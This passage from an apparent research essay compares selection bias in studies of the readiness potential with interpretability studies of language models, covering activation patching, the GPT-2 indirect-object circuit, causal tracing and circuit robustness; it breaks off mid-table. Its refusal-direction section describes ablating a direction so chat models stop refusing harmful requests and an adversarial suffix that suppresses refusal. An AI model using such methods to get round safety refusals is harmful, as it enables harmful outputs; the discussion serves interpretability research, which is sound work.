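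They concluded that the matches were false positives and that they had no evidence of genuine readiness potentials except just before voluntary movements. This counts against a purely random origin. If the readiness potential were only an ordinary fluctuation that happened to end in a movement, fluctuations with the same shape and scalp distribution should also occur at other times. Schurger was an author of both this study and the best-known random account, which the study appeared to contradict.

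The study is strong evidence against that account only if its search could have found a real readiness potential. Neuroskeptic (2019), in *The Ghost of Libet Returns*, points out that similarity to the template rose only slightly even just before voluntary movements, where the average is known to contain the potential. A method that barely detects the potential there would probably miss it elsewhere.

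In their later review, Schurger, Hu and colleagues also argue that searching single trials for a slow rise will mostly find slow rises in the noise, because the noise in a scalp recording is much stronger than the signal. These rises have nothing to do with the weaker fluctuations that the accumulator model describes. The researchers call for recordings from inside the brain, where the signal is clearer.

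However, the false positives show why trials without a movement are needed. Anyone who looked for readiness potentials only in single trials before movements would find some and have no reason to doubt them.

Another result seems to favour an early decision. In one study, the voltage varied less from trial to trial as a self-initiated movement approached, and this variability fell faster than it did before movements made in response to a signal. Proponents of an early decision can explain this as the brain settling into a consistent preparation process. Schurger, Hu and colleagues reply that the accumulator model can produce the same pattern if its noise decreases before a movement. The reply is reasonable, but it adds an assumption to a model whose main attraction was its simplicity.

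### Comparing movements with matched waits

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026) asked how early a computer could distinguish a trial that would end in a movement from one that would not. They did not search for a particular shape in the brain activity.

Participants watched a slideshow of nature photographs. The word "manual" or "automatic" appeared before each picture. On manual trials, they looked at the picture for about three seconds or more, then pressed a button whenever they wanted to see the next one. On automatic trials, they only watched, and the picture changed by itself. The computer drew the automatic delays from the same participant's waiting times on manual trials, so both kinds of trial lasted about equally long and ended with a new picture.

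The change of picture gives the researcher a definite time zero on trials without a movement. Such trials are otherwise awkward to analyse in this field because they have no movement onset to align the recordings to.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues analysed recordings from 15 people, who each completed between 350 and 1,400 trials. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on half-second windows of the recordings. They moved the window forward in steps of 0.02 seconds, trained a new classifier at each position, and tested each one on trials left out of its training.

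They measured the classifier's success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen movement trial than to a randomly chosen no-movement trial. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When they averaged the movement trials in the traditional way, they found the familiar slow rise. They then compared the start of this rise with the time when the classifier began to succeed, using three standard definitions of when a curve starts to rise.

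| Definition of the start | Averaged signal, before the movement | Classifier, before the movement |
|---|---|---|
| By eye: the last time the curve leaves its baseline | 1.13 s | 0.44 s |
| The point that encloses 90% of the area under the rise | 0.77 s | 0.34 s |
| The first of three successive points that differ significantly from the baseline | 0.53 s | 0.10 s |

By every definition, the averaged signal began well before the classifier could separate the trials. The classifier did even worse for individual participants, and the median participant's AUC did not stay reliably above 0.5 until 0.02 seconds after the button press. Just after the press, the average AUC reached 0.87, so the classifier worked well once the movement had begun.

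The average of the automatic trials also rose slightly before the picture changed. The rise began about a second before the change when judged by eye, or 0.22 seconds before according to the significance test. Participants weren't about to move on these trials, but they were expecting a new picture. Other researchers have found slow potentials before expected events that require no movement, and these look much like the readiness potential. Some of the rise before a self-paced movement may therefore reflect what people expect to happen next.

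The slideshow differs from Libet's task because the pictures give people a reason to press the button at one time rather than another. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues therefore tested three more people on a version closer to Libet's, with no pictures, and got much the same result. They also tried other kinds of classifier, including one that used only the slope of the voltage, the feature that proponents of an early decision emphasise. It also could not separate the trials until shortly before the movement.

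### Why earlier studies could predict movements sooner

Several earlier studies had reported that brain activity predicts a movement long before it happens. They typically trained a classifier to distinguish the window just before a movement from a window earlier in the same trial. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues applied this method to their own recordings, they could now "predict" movements earlier, by about one second in single trials and about two seconds using the AUC.

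A classifier can succeed at this comparison without any information about movement. Scalp voltage drifts slowly, so two windows tend to differ more the further apart they are in time. If the reference window always lies about three seconds before the movement, later windows differ from it more as they approach the movement. The classifier can learn this difference and appear to detect the coming movement when it has only learned how much time has passed.

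The researchers confirmed this with two sets of artificial data, one from the accumulator model and one of plain autocorrelated noise with no movements in it. The comparison with an earlier window produced a steadily rising AUC in both. When they instead split each set at random into supposed movement and no-movement trials and compared the two halves, the AUC stayed near 0.5, as it had to, because both halves came from the same source. The first result shows that a rising AUC is not evidence of an early decision unless the comparison includes trials without a movement.

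The early window can't serve as a negative case because it comes from a trial that also ended in a movement. Both sides of the comparison therefore come from trials the researcher selected because a movement occurred.

### What the reviewers doubted

The journal eLife published the paper with two reviews. One reviewer said it strongly confirmed what earlier work had suggested. The other praised the control condition but doubted the main conclusion. The published version is marked "Not revised" and includes no reply to the reviews, so the only answers from Jeay-Bizot and colleagues are arguments already in the paper.

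The main objection is that the conclusion depends on a null result. With 15 participants, a failure to separate the trials early on might mean that there was no early difference, or that the difference was too small to detect. The reviewer noted that the average AUC was slightly, though not significantly, above 0.5 well before the last tenth of a second. The averaged voltages of the two conditions also seemed to diverge about half a second before the movement.

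Jeay-Bizot and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that the classifier was powerful, because it did very well around the time of the movement and also detected slow changes seconds before it when they compared each window with an earlier one. They add that its performance stopped improving after about 300 trials per person.

The reviewer was rightly unconvinced, because detecting the large signals that accompany a movement doesn't show that a method can detect small ones a second earlier. The comparison with an earlier window is no better as a check, because it gave high scores even for artificial noise. High scores on real recordings therefore don't show that the classifier had detected the readiness potential. A more useful check would be to add an artificial rise of realistic size to some of the automatic trials and see whether the classifier could find it.

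The accumulator model suggests how small the early difference might be. In the table of average activity above, *x* was 0.267 one second before it reached the threshold, compared with 0.22 at a random moment. *x* varies so much that even someone who could observe it perfectly would achieve an AUC of only about 0.64 at that point, and the noise in scalp recordings would bring this much closer to 0.5. A late-decision account therefore also predicts a faint early difference, so finding one with a classifier would not refute that account.

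The near-chance results count against a strong, consistent early signal that scalp electrodes can pick up, which is what many people took the readiness potential to be, but they don't prove that the early activity is irrelevant to the movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues limit their claim in roughly this way, and accept that an early commitment might be visible in individual neurons.

The reviewer also questioned the half-second windows. When the researchers report success 0.1 seconds before the movement, the classifier has used data from 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before it, so earlier activity may have contributed. But neighbouring windows share most of their data. If the classifier fails on a window that ends 0.2 seconds before the movement and succeeds on one that ends 0.1 seconds before, the activity between those two points probably supplied most of the useful information. As the reviewer suggested,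 shorter windows would settle the question.

The reviewer suspected that the researchers had not applied a standard correction for electrical noise, and warned that the way they reduced the sampling rate could have distorted the data. Either problem would make a small early difference harder to find, so reanalysing the existing recordings might change the result.

The automatic trials may also not be good negative cases. A participant who has just read the word "automatic" knows that no press is required, so these are not trials in which a movement could easily have occurred but did not. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply that any such mismatch should make the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart, which makes the classifier's early failure more striking. This reply works for their negative result but would not work for a positive one, because a classifier that succeeded two seconds before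 the press might only have detected that participants remembered which word they had read. The classifier could tell the trials apart to some extent while the word was on the screen, with an AUC that peaked at about 0.65 in individual participants.

### Predictions several seconds ahead in mice

Recordings from mice seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut and colleagues (2022) reported that they could predict self-initiated actions several seconds in advance using widefield calcium imaging, which measures activity across much of the surface of the cortex by the light that active cells give off. This method measures brain activity much more directly than scalp voltages do, so it might reveal an early signal that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues could not detect.

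The mouse study did not use independent trials without a movement. According to Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, it compared the activity before each movement with randomly chosen stretches of activity from the same trials. This improves on a fixed early window, because the stretches lie at varying times from the movement. But every stretch still comes from a trial that ended in a movement. The comparison can therefore show that activity changes as the movement approaches, but not how often the same change occurs in a mouse that then stays still.

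The result therefore fits both accounts. Mice may decide seconds in advance, or slow changes in their state may make a movement gradually more likely without committing them to it. eLife's editors praised the range of analyses but questioned how much the findings reveal about voluntary action specifically. A mouse version of the slideshow experiment would be more informative. It would include trials in which the same reward arrived after the same delays but the mouse did nothing to obtain it.

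Predictions from human brain scans raise similar doubts. Researchers using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, have reported predicting free decisions several seconds before people made them. Schurger, Hu and colleagues note that the accuracy was statistically significant but only slightly better than guessing. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues add that in one such study, the researchers again aligned all their data to the movement.

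### What remains of Libet's argument

Libet's inference depends on the readiness potential starting when people decide to move, and no study described here establishes that it does. Several findings suggest that people commit to the movement much later. In one experiment, people could still cancel a self-initiated movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. The pathway from the motor cortex to the muscles also becomes abruptly more excitable only in the last 100 milliseconds or so before the muscles contract. If the decision comes at about this time, the people in Libet's experiment were roughly right when they reported an urge about 150 milliseconds before moving.

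The late-decision account is therefore better supported, although its supporters have not shown directly that genuine readiness potentials occur without movements. Travers and colleagues looked for such potentials and found none they considered genuine. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues tested a different question, whether early activity predicts movement. One of the reviewers also observed that comparing trials with and without a movement provides evidence about movement, not about the intention to move.

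The readiness potential may reflect a cause of movement even if it predicts movement poorly. In the accumulator model, most upward fluctuations don't lead to a movement, so the probability that a given fluctuation is sufficient for one is low. When a movement does occur, though, it usually would not have occurred *at that moment* without the fluctuation, so the probability of necessity is high. But the probability that the fluctuation was necessary for the person to move at all during the trial is close to zero, because the constant push towards moving would soon have let another fluctuation reach the threshold.

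## Where do studies of language models select on the behaviour?

Researchers who study voluntary movement find it hard to identify moments when someone could have moved but didn't. Researchers who study language models can get a negative case, where the behaviour doesn't occur, by running one more prompt. Yet the best-known studies of how models produce a behaviour rely mainly on prompts that produce it.

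### Four places where selection enters

Suppose a researcher studies how a model names capital cities, using only prompts such as "The capital of France is", 500 in all. A component that matters for these prompts might matter just as much for naming rivers, or for completing any sentence that ends in a name. Using only prompts written to elicit the behaviour therefore weakens the claim that a component is specific to it.

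Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 prompts correctly, and the researcher drops the 150 it gets wrong. A component that is strongly active on 95% of the 350 may be just as active on the dropped prompts, in which case its activity can't explain why the model succeeded on some prompts and failed on others. Dropping the failures therefore weakens any claim that the component makes a correct answer more likely or is sufficient for one.

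The researcher then interprets a feature by reading the 20 passages in which it is most active. All 20 mention capitals, so the researcher labels it "capital cities". This time the researcher has selected on the component, which fills in part of the upper row of the four-cell table instead of the left column. The passages can't show how often the model deals with capitals while the feature is inactive, so they aren't evidence that the feature is necessary. They also don't cover lower levels of activity, where the feature may respond to something else.

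Automated methods improve on this by testing whether a written description predicts when the feature is active in new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a test separates active from inactive contexts but doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. They add that descriptions can score well even on random structure.

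Finally, a researcher may have studied ten behaviours and written up only the one with a neat circuit. That circuit may be real, but readers who see only the successes can't tell how often a small, comprehensible circuit produces a model's behaviour.

### Patching in two directions

A patching experiment tests different things depending on which run receives the copied activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the behaviour being studied is answering "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is a positive case and the Louvre prompt is a negative one.

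In *noising*, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the Louvre run. If the model stops answering "Rome", the original activation was necessary for that answer. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt and inserts the same component's activation from the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation was sufficient. Noising starts from a case where the behaviour occurred, as the probability of necessity does, and denoising starts from a case where it did not, as the probability of sufficiency does.

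The two tests can find different components. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. C might need input from both, or from only one.

| | Noising one at a time finds | Denoising one at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| **C needs both A and B** | A, B and C | C |
| **C needs either A or B** | C | A, B and C |

Denoising can also overstate the importance of components near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If a researcher copies only the neuron's activation into a run on random words, the model outputs "Prize", because that activation already includes the information the head copied. Noising would have identified the head as well as the neuron.

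Denoising uses a negative case, but this does not fully solve the problem of selection, because the researcher built that case to differ from the positive one only in the landmark. This makes it an excellent matched control for the landmark, since any effect must come from the switch between the Colosseum and the Louvre. For the same reason, patching in either direction will miss components that treat the two prompts alike, such as those that recognise a statement about a location.

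The result is also weak evidence about ordinary negatives, because nearly all the text in which a model doesn't say "Rome" has nothing to do with landmarks. Inserting the Colosseum activation into a recipe might have no effect or might produce nonsense. Denoising could succeed on every pair of landmarks even if the probability of sufficiency across all negative cases were close to zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts used, and recommend trying several kinds of altered prompt. In practice, people still use short labels for these results without the warning. For example, the documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lists noising as a measure of "necessity" and denoising as a measure of "sufficiency".

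### Indirect objects in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the first detailed studies of a circuit in a real language model, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They chose this task partly because a person can state how to solve it: find the names, discard any that is repeated, and output the one that is left. They were open about this choice, but success on a task chosen this way can't show how many other tasks have a comprehensible circuit.

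"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Every template called for an indirect object, so the selection happened when the templates were written. There was little need to drop failures, because the model scored the indirect object's name above the subject's in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

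That measure of success compares only two words. The average probability of the correct name was 49%, so about half went to other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7% and uses the task because the model gets some prompts right and some wrong. The two studies probably count success differently. If "Mary" must be more probable than every other word, not just "John", the same task may supply plenty of negative cases.

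Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its activation with its average over sentences containing three different names. This erases information about which names appeared and whether one was repeated, but keeps anything these sentences share with sentences that repeat a name, such as the fact that a name comes next. The method would therefore miss heads that only establish that a name is needed.

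A circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the full model's performance when all the other heads were removed. Performance was measured by the gap between the scores of the two names. This is good evidence that the 26 heads are jointly sufficient for most of the behaviour on these prompts when the blocks of neurons are left intact.

The evidence for necessity was weaker. Removing all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output shrank the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over. Another test was for *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to lose about the same amount of performance when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst choices found some for which the two differed by up to 87% of the original performance. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the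 circuit left out.

Researchers later found similar backups elsewhere. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that these backups restore about 70% of a removed component's contribution, so ablation would reveal only about 30% of it.

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the circuit works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so an extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

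This is the study's most persuasive test, because the circuit predicted failures on prompts that weren't used to find it. In this test, the heads that normally suppress the repeated name also attended to the second "Mary", which they did not do on the original prompts or the three-name ones. Wang and colleagues write that this pattern is beyond their analysis.

### Where a model keeps its facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a larger version of GPT-2 stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They had the model complete sentences about facts and kept the ones in which it named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. They then sampled 1,000 of these, so all 1,000 were positive cases by design.

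Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising. They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the words that name the subject. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal activation to its normal value. If the correct answer became likely again, they inferred that the restored activation carried the fact.

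"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" found that restoring activations was most effective just before the answer, as expected, and unexpectedly also at the last word of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring one activation at that word raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 points. Restoring several layers of one type there recovered up to 6.6 points for blocks of neurons and only 1.6 for attention. The paper proposed that the middle blocks of neurons store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

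Causal tracing alone doesn't test whether those blocks are necessary in a normal run, because it only restores activations in damaged runs. Meng and colleagues came closer to testing this by freezing the blocks of neurons in their damaged state while restoring earlier activations. The restored activations then lost their effect, so the effect depended on the blocks. But the subject in this run was still scrambled, which made it an artificial negative case that no user could produce by typing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the method is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less noise the model can still recover the correct answer.

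Keeping only facts the model gets right also excludes the natural negative case, a fact it gets wrong. If the middle layers are just as important when the model places a building in the wrong city, they may process names in general, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers may arise elsewhere. A sample of correct answers can't test this. Later work kept the filter. When Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger models, they dropped prompts that those models would have answered differently, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes causal tracing as a procedure for a "correctly-predicted" prompt and answer.

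Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis with a second experiment, in which they changed the weights of one middle block to insert a new fact. In one benchmark, the unedited model gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time and the edited model 99.8%. These tests did not filter for facts the model already knew.

The edit's success doesn't show that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Ordinary retraining of a single layer, for which Meng and colleagues chose one near the start of the network, inserted 99.6% of the facts in the same benchmark. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing indicates which layer to edit and found that it doesn't. It concludes that tracing and editing bear on different questions, so a successful edit is not evidence about where the fact was originally stored. Causal tracing may still show where information about a subject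 is present.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both harmful and harmless requests to study 13 chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. For each model, they averaged its activations separately over 128 requests of each kind, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's activations.

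Arditi and colleagues then removed the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests, and refusals fell sharply. When they added it to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models refused these too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. They concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

Removing the direction when the model would otherwise refuse tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and adding it when the model would otherwise comply tests whether it is sufficient. This design is considerably better than one that uses only cases of refusal. But the validation and test prompts were filtered, as an appendix describes, to exclude harmful requests that the model would probably not have refused and harmless requests that it probably would have.

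| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Kept | Dropped |
| **Harmless request** | Dropped | Kept |

Among the prompts Arditi and colleagues kept, every harmful request was refused and every harmless one was answered, so these prompts can't show whether the direction represents refusal or the harmfulness that leads to it. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". The model's refusal to discuss yoga included the claim that yoga can be dangerous, as one would expect if they had added a signal of harm.

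In a separate experiment, they did examine harmful requests that a model answered. They used one small model and one *adversarial suffix*, a string of odd text that stops the model from refusing when added to a request. Activity along the direction fell to about the level for harmless requests with this suffix, but stayed high with a random suffix of the same length. The prompts with the random suffix are close to ideal matched controls, because they contain the same requests.

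This does not clearly favour refusal over harm. Although the request was still harmful, the suffix shifted the attention of important heads from the request to itself, so the model may have represented less of the harm too.

If adding a direction makes a model refuse, that is weak evidence that the direction represents refusal, because it may represent harmfulness instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, but that the two have opposite effects on a specially designed task. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.16 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles) in the model GPT-OSS.

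Arditi and colleagues also selected the direction by its effects. They computed one candidate for each combination of layer and position in the text, discarded any that failed to induce refusal, and kept the one whose removal best prevented it. They then tested it on new prompts, so its effects are not a fluke of the search. But they designed the search to find one direction that worked rather than to count how many would, and they describe the paper as "more of an existence proof". *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that infinitely many directions, forming a multi-dimensional cone, can control refusal.

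The original paper contains exceptions to the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. Chat models often receive a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's request. With the direction removed and no system prompt, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. With the direction still removed but the default system prompt added, it complied with 22.6%, and the largest Llama-2 model with 4.4%. Some of the remaining answers may have failed for other reasons, but these models can apparently still refuse without the direction. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without a system prompt, so how necessary the direction is depends on both the model and its instructions.

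The refusal direction depends on the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including requests that are too vague to answer and requests for things the model can't do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in four categories unrelated to safety. Arditi and colleagues' sample didn't include those kinds of refusals because they had looked for refusals only among harmful requests.

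Joad and colleagues also found support for the simpler view. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. Adding any of the separate directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused, though the style of the refusals differed.

Their test set contained 50 prompts from each cell of the table above, including the two cells that Arditi and colleagues had dropped. Strengthening any of the directions tested made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A sample of only harmful requests would not have shown the extra refusals of harmless ones.

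### What a patching result licenses

The paper by Joshi and colleagues sets out which conclusions each kind of experiment can support. It uses Pearl's "causal ladder", whose three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The three rungs apply to refusal as follows.

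| Evidence | What a researcher may conclude | What they may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in this run | It would work for other prompts |

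A patching result belongs in the second row because it shows that a particular replacement changes the output by some average amount over a particular set of prompts. Researchers often then call the patched component "the mechanism", which implies both that the behaviour needs it and that no other component could produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching establishes neither. They recommend testing with both noising and denoising as a step towards justifying the term, and treat uniqueness as a further claim needing its own evidence.

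Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the third rung because it concerns what would have happened on a specific prompt, and they consider most such claims unverifiable with current evidence. This seems too strict for language models. If a model always chooses its most probable next word, as the models in the refusal study did, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a component ablated and see exactly what the model would have answered. The difficulty, as in a brain, is deciding what counts as removing the component, because different kinds of ablation can give different results. Joshi and colleagues are right that a claim of necessity has to specify which kind it means.

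A study can choose the right rung of the ladder of causation and still select on the behaviour. If it averages an intervention's effect over 1,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, the average describes only such prompts.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how common overstatement is. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call this a pilot study and attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to bad experiments. The count depends on how they translated everyday verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" into causal claims, and other readers might classify some claims differently.

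### Does the behaviour have to be there first?

Many interpretability researchers would defend the filters on practical grounds. If a model can't correctly complete a prompt about where the Space Needle is, adding noise to the name can't remove a correct answer, and restoring an activation can't bring one back. Including such prompts would only shrink the average effect. For a related reason, Joad and colleagues searched for refusal features only among harmful requests the model correctly refused and harmless ones it correctly answered. They wanted to exclude cases in which the model was already behaving anomalously.

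Wang and colleagues defend studying narrow tasks in general by comparing them to model organisms such as fruit flies, which biologists study in detail because much of what they learn applies to other species. The comparison has held up fairly well for backup heads, which researchers have since found outside the original task, but it gives less support to treating any particular circuit as typical.

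The practical defence is correct for noising and ablation. These experiments test whether a behaviour disappears, so they need cases in which it is present. But the defence doesn't justify leaving the failures out of the rest of the study. Once researchers have found a component, they can measure its activity on the dropped prompts by running the model once more on each. Those prompts are also natural cases in which to try switching the component on. Joad and colleagues divide the work roughly this way, using correct outcomes to find the features and all four groups of prompts to test interventions.

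## Do circuits found on selected prompts hold on other inputs?

Several groups have tested published circuits on prompts that the original studies left out, on reworded prompts and on different tasks. The circuits often do worse than the original results suggested. One possible reason is that the original prompts were selected because the behaviour occurred. Researchers may also have ablated the rest of the model differently, or searched with too few prompts to find the same circuit twice, and adding prompts where the behaviour did not occur would fix neither problem.

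### Different prompts for the same task

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance at completing sentences with the indirect object. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured this circuit again while varying the details of the test.

The circuit scored consistently lower when the repeated name came second, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", than when it came first, as in "When John and Mary". Scores also varied between individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

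The result also depends on how researchers average across prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 0.5 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too.

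When Miller and colleagues cut every connection outside the circuit, instead of ablating every head outside it, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit usually separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name sentence rather than an average over many, but this difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. The task and the circuit stayed the same, so these differences come from the ablation, not from prompt selection.

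The choice of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had built to run a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in it carries only information about each character's position. Replacing the connection's signal with zero destroys that information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. But positions are the same in every input, so replacing the signal with one from another input changes nothing, and by that test the connection doesn't belong. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it.

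### Averages that hide subsets

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, gives an example of an average that misleads even though the ablation is sound. A feature seemed important for the indirect-object task when judged by its average effect over all the prompts, but its activity showed that it was involved only in sentences of the "When John and Mary" kind.

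Suppose ablating a feature lowers the preference for the right name by 2 points on each of 50 prompts in one order and has no effect on 50 prompts in the other. The average effect is 1 point, and a researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the feature contributes to the task as a whole. Collecting more prompts in both orders would make the estimate more precise, but half of the prompts would still show no effect.

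The same note describes a worse case from research on *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to make some answer more likely. The average probability of that answer rose smoothly as they strengthened the direction, but steering made the answer less likely in a substantial fraction of examples. These reversals violate monotonicity, the assumption that switching a component on never prevents the behaviour, so the standard formulas for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency would not apply.

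Reporting the effect separately for each name order would have solved the problem of the two orders, but including prompts that the model gets wrong would not have, because both orders elicit the behaviour. The note recommends publishing the variance alongside the average, and warns that removing prompts until the variance is small could easily turn into choosing the data to fit the result.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether circuits match their models prompt by prompt in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They reasoned that if a circuit is equivalent to the full model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. They also tested whether removing the circuit eliminates the model's ability to do the task, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. Two circuits deliberately built into small models passed all three tests. None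 of the four circuits discovered in trained models passed the equivalence test, and the indirect-object circuit failed all three.

These tests are strict. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, even though it might approximate the model very well. Shi and colleagues add that the discovered circuits are still far from random collections of components.

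*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested three circuits and found that each did far worse on some pairs of prompts than on average. For each circuit, it compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's on a random sample of a million pairs. One prompt in each pair supplied the input and the other supplied the replacement activations. The most reliable circuit was for the "greater-than" task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

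### Different samples of prompts

Researchers can also repeat the search for a circuit to see whether they find the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) for three language models and three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making greater-than comparisons, and matching a verb to a singular or plural subject.

They first measured how much each connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. When they patched connections one at a time, the standard deviation of a typical connection's effect was about half its mean. Exact patching is slow, so most automatic searches estimate the effects from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. With one common gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

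They then generated 100 new samples by *bootstrapping*, drawing at random from the original prompts and allowing repeats. Each sample leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts and includes others more than once. They searched for a circuit using each sample and compared the circuits by their *overlap*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of seven connections that share five have an overlap of 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56.

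| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is somewhat robust to changes in wording, while the specific connections vary with the sample. But they did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so the averages in the table cover different sets of tasks.

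The bootstrapping result mainly concerns sampling noise, because all the samples came from the same pool of prompts. Adding negative cases would not by itself make the circuits more stable. The method mattered at least as much as the sample. In one Llama model, changing how the scores were combined and what was patched in reduced a greater-than circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit to 0.086.

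Many of these circuits also reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly. Those for indirect objects in that Llama model had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. We should expect a search that has not found a good circuit to return different bad ones from run to run. The result is still a fair criticism of studies that publish the circuit from a single search. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrapped samples exceeds 0.8.

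### Different tasks

Even if a circuit is stable across prompts for one task, the model might also use it for every other task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both *consistency*, whether the same parts recur across prompts for one task, and *specificity*, whether those parts are particular to that task. They studied five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and two sets of science questions.

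For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the parts of the model by estimated importance and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of parts that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They did this once with large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once with individual neurons. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the accuracy it lost when they ablated another task's circuit.

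| | Large components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
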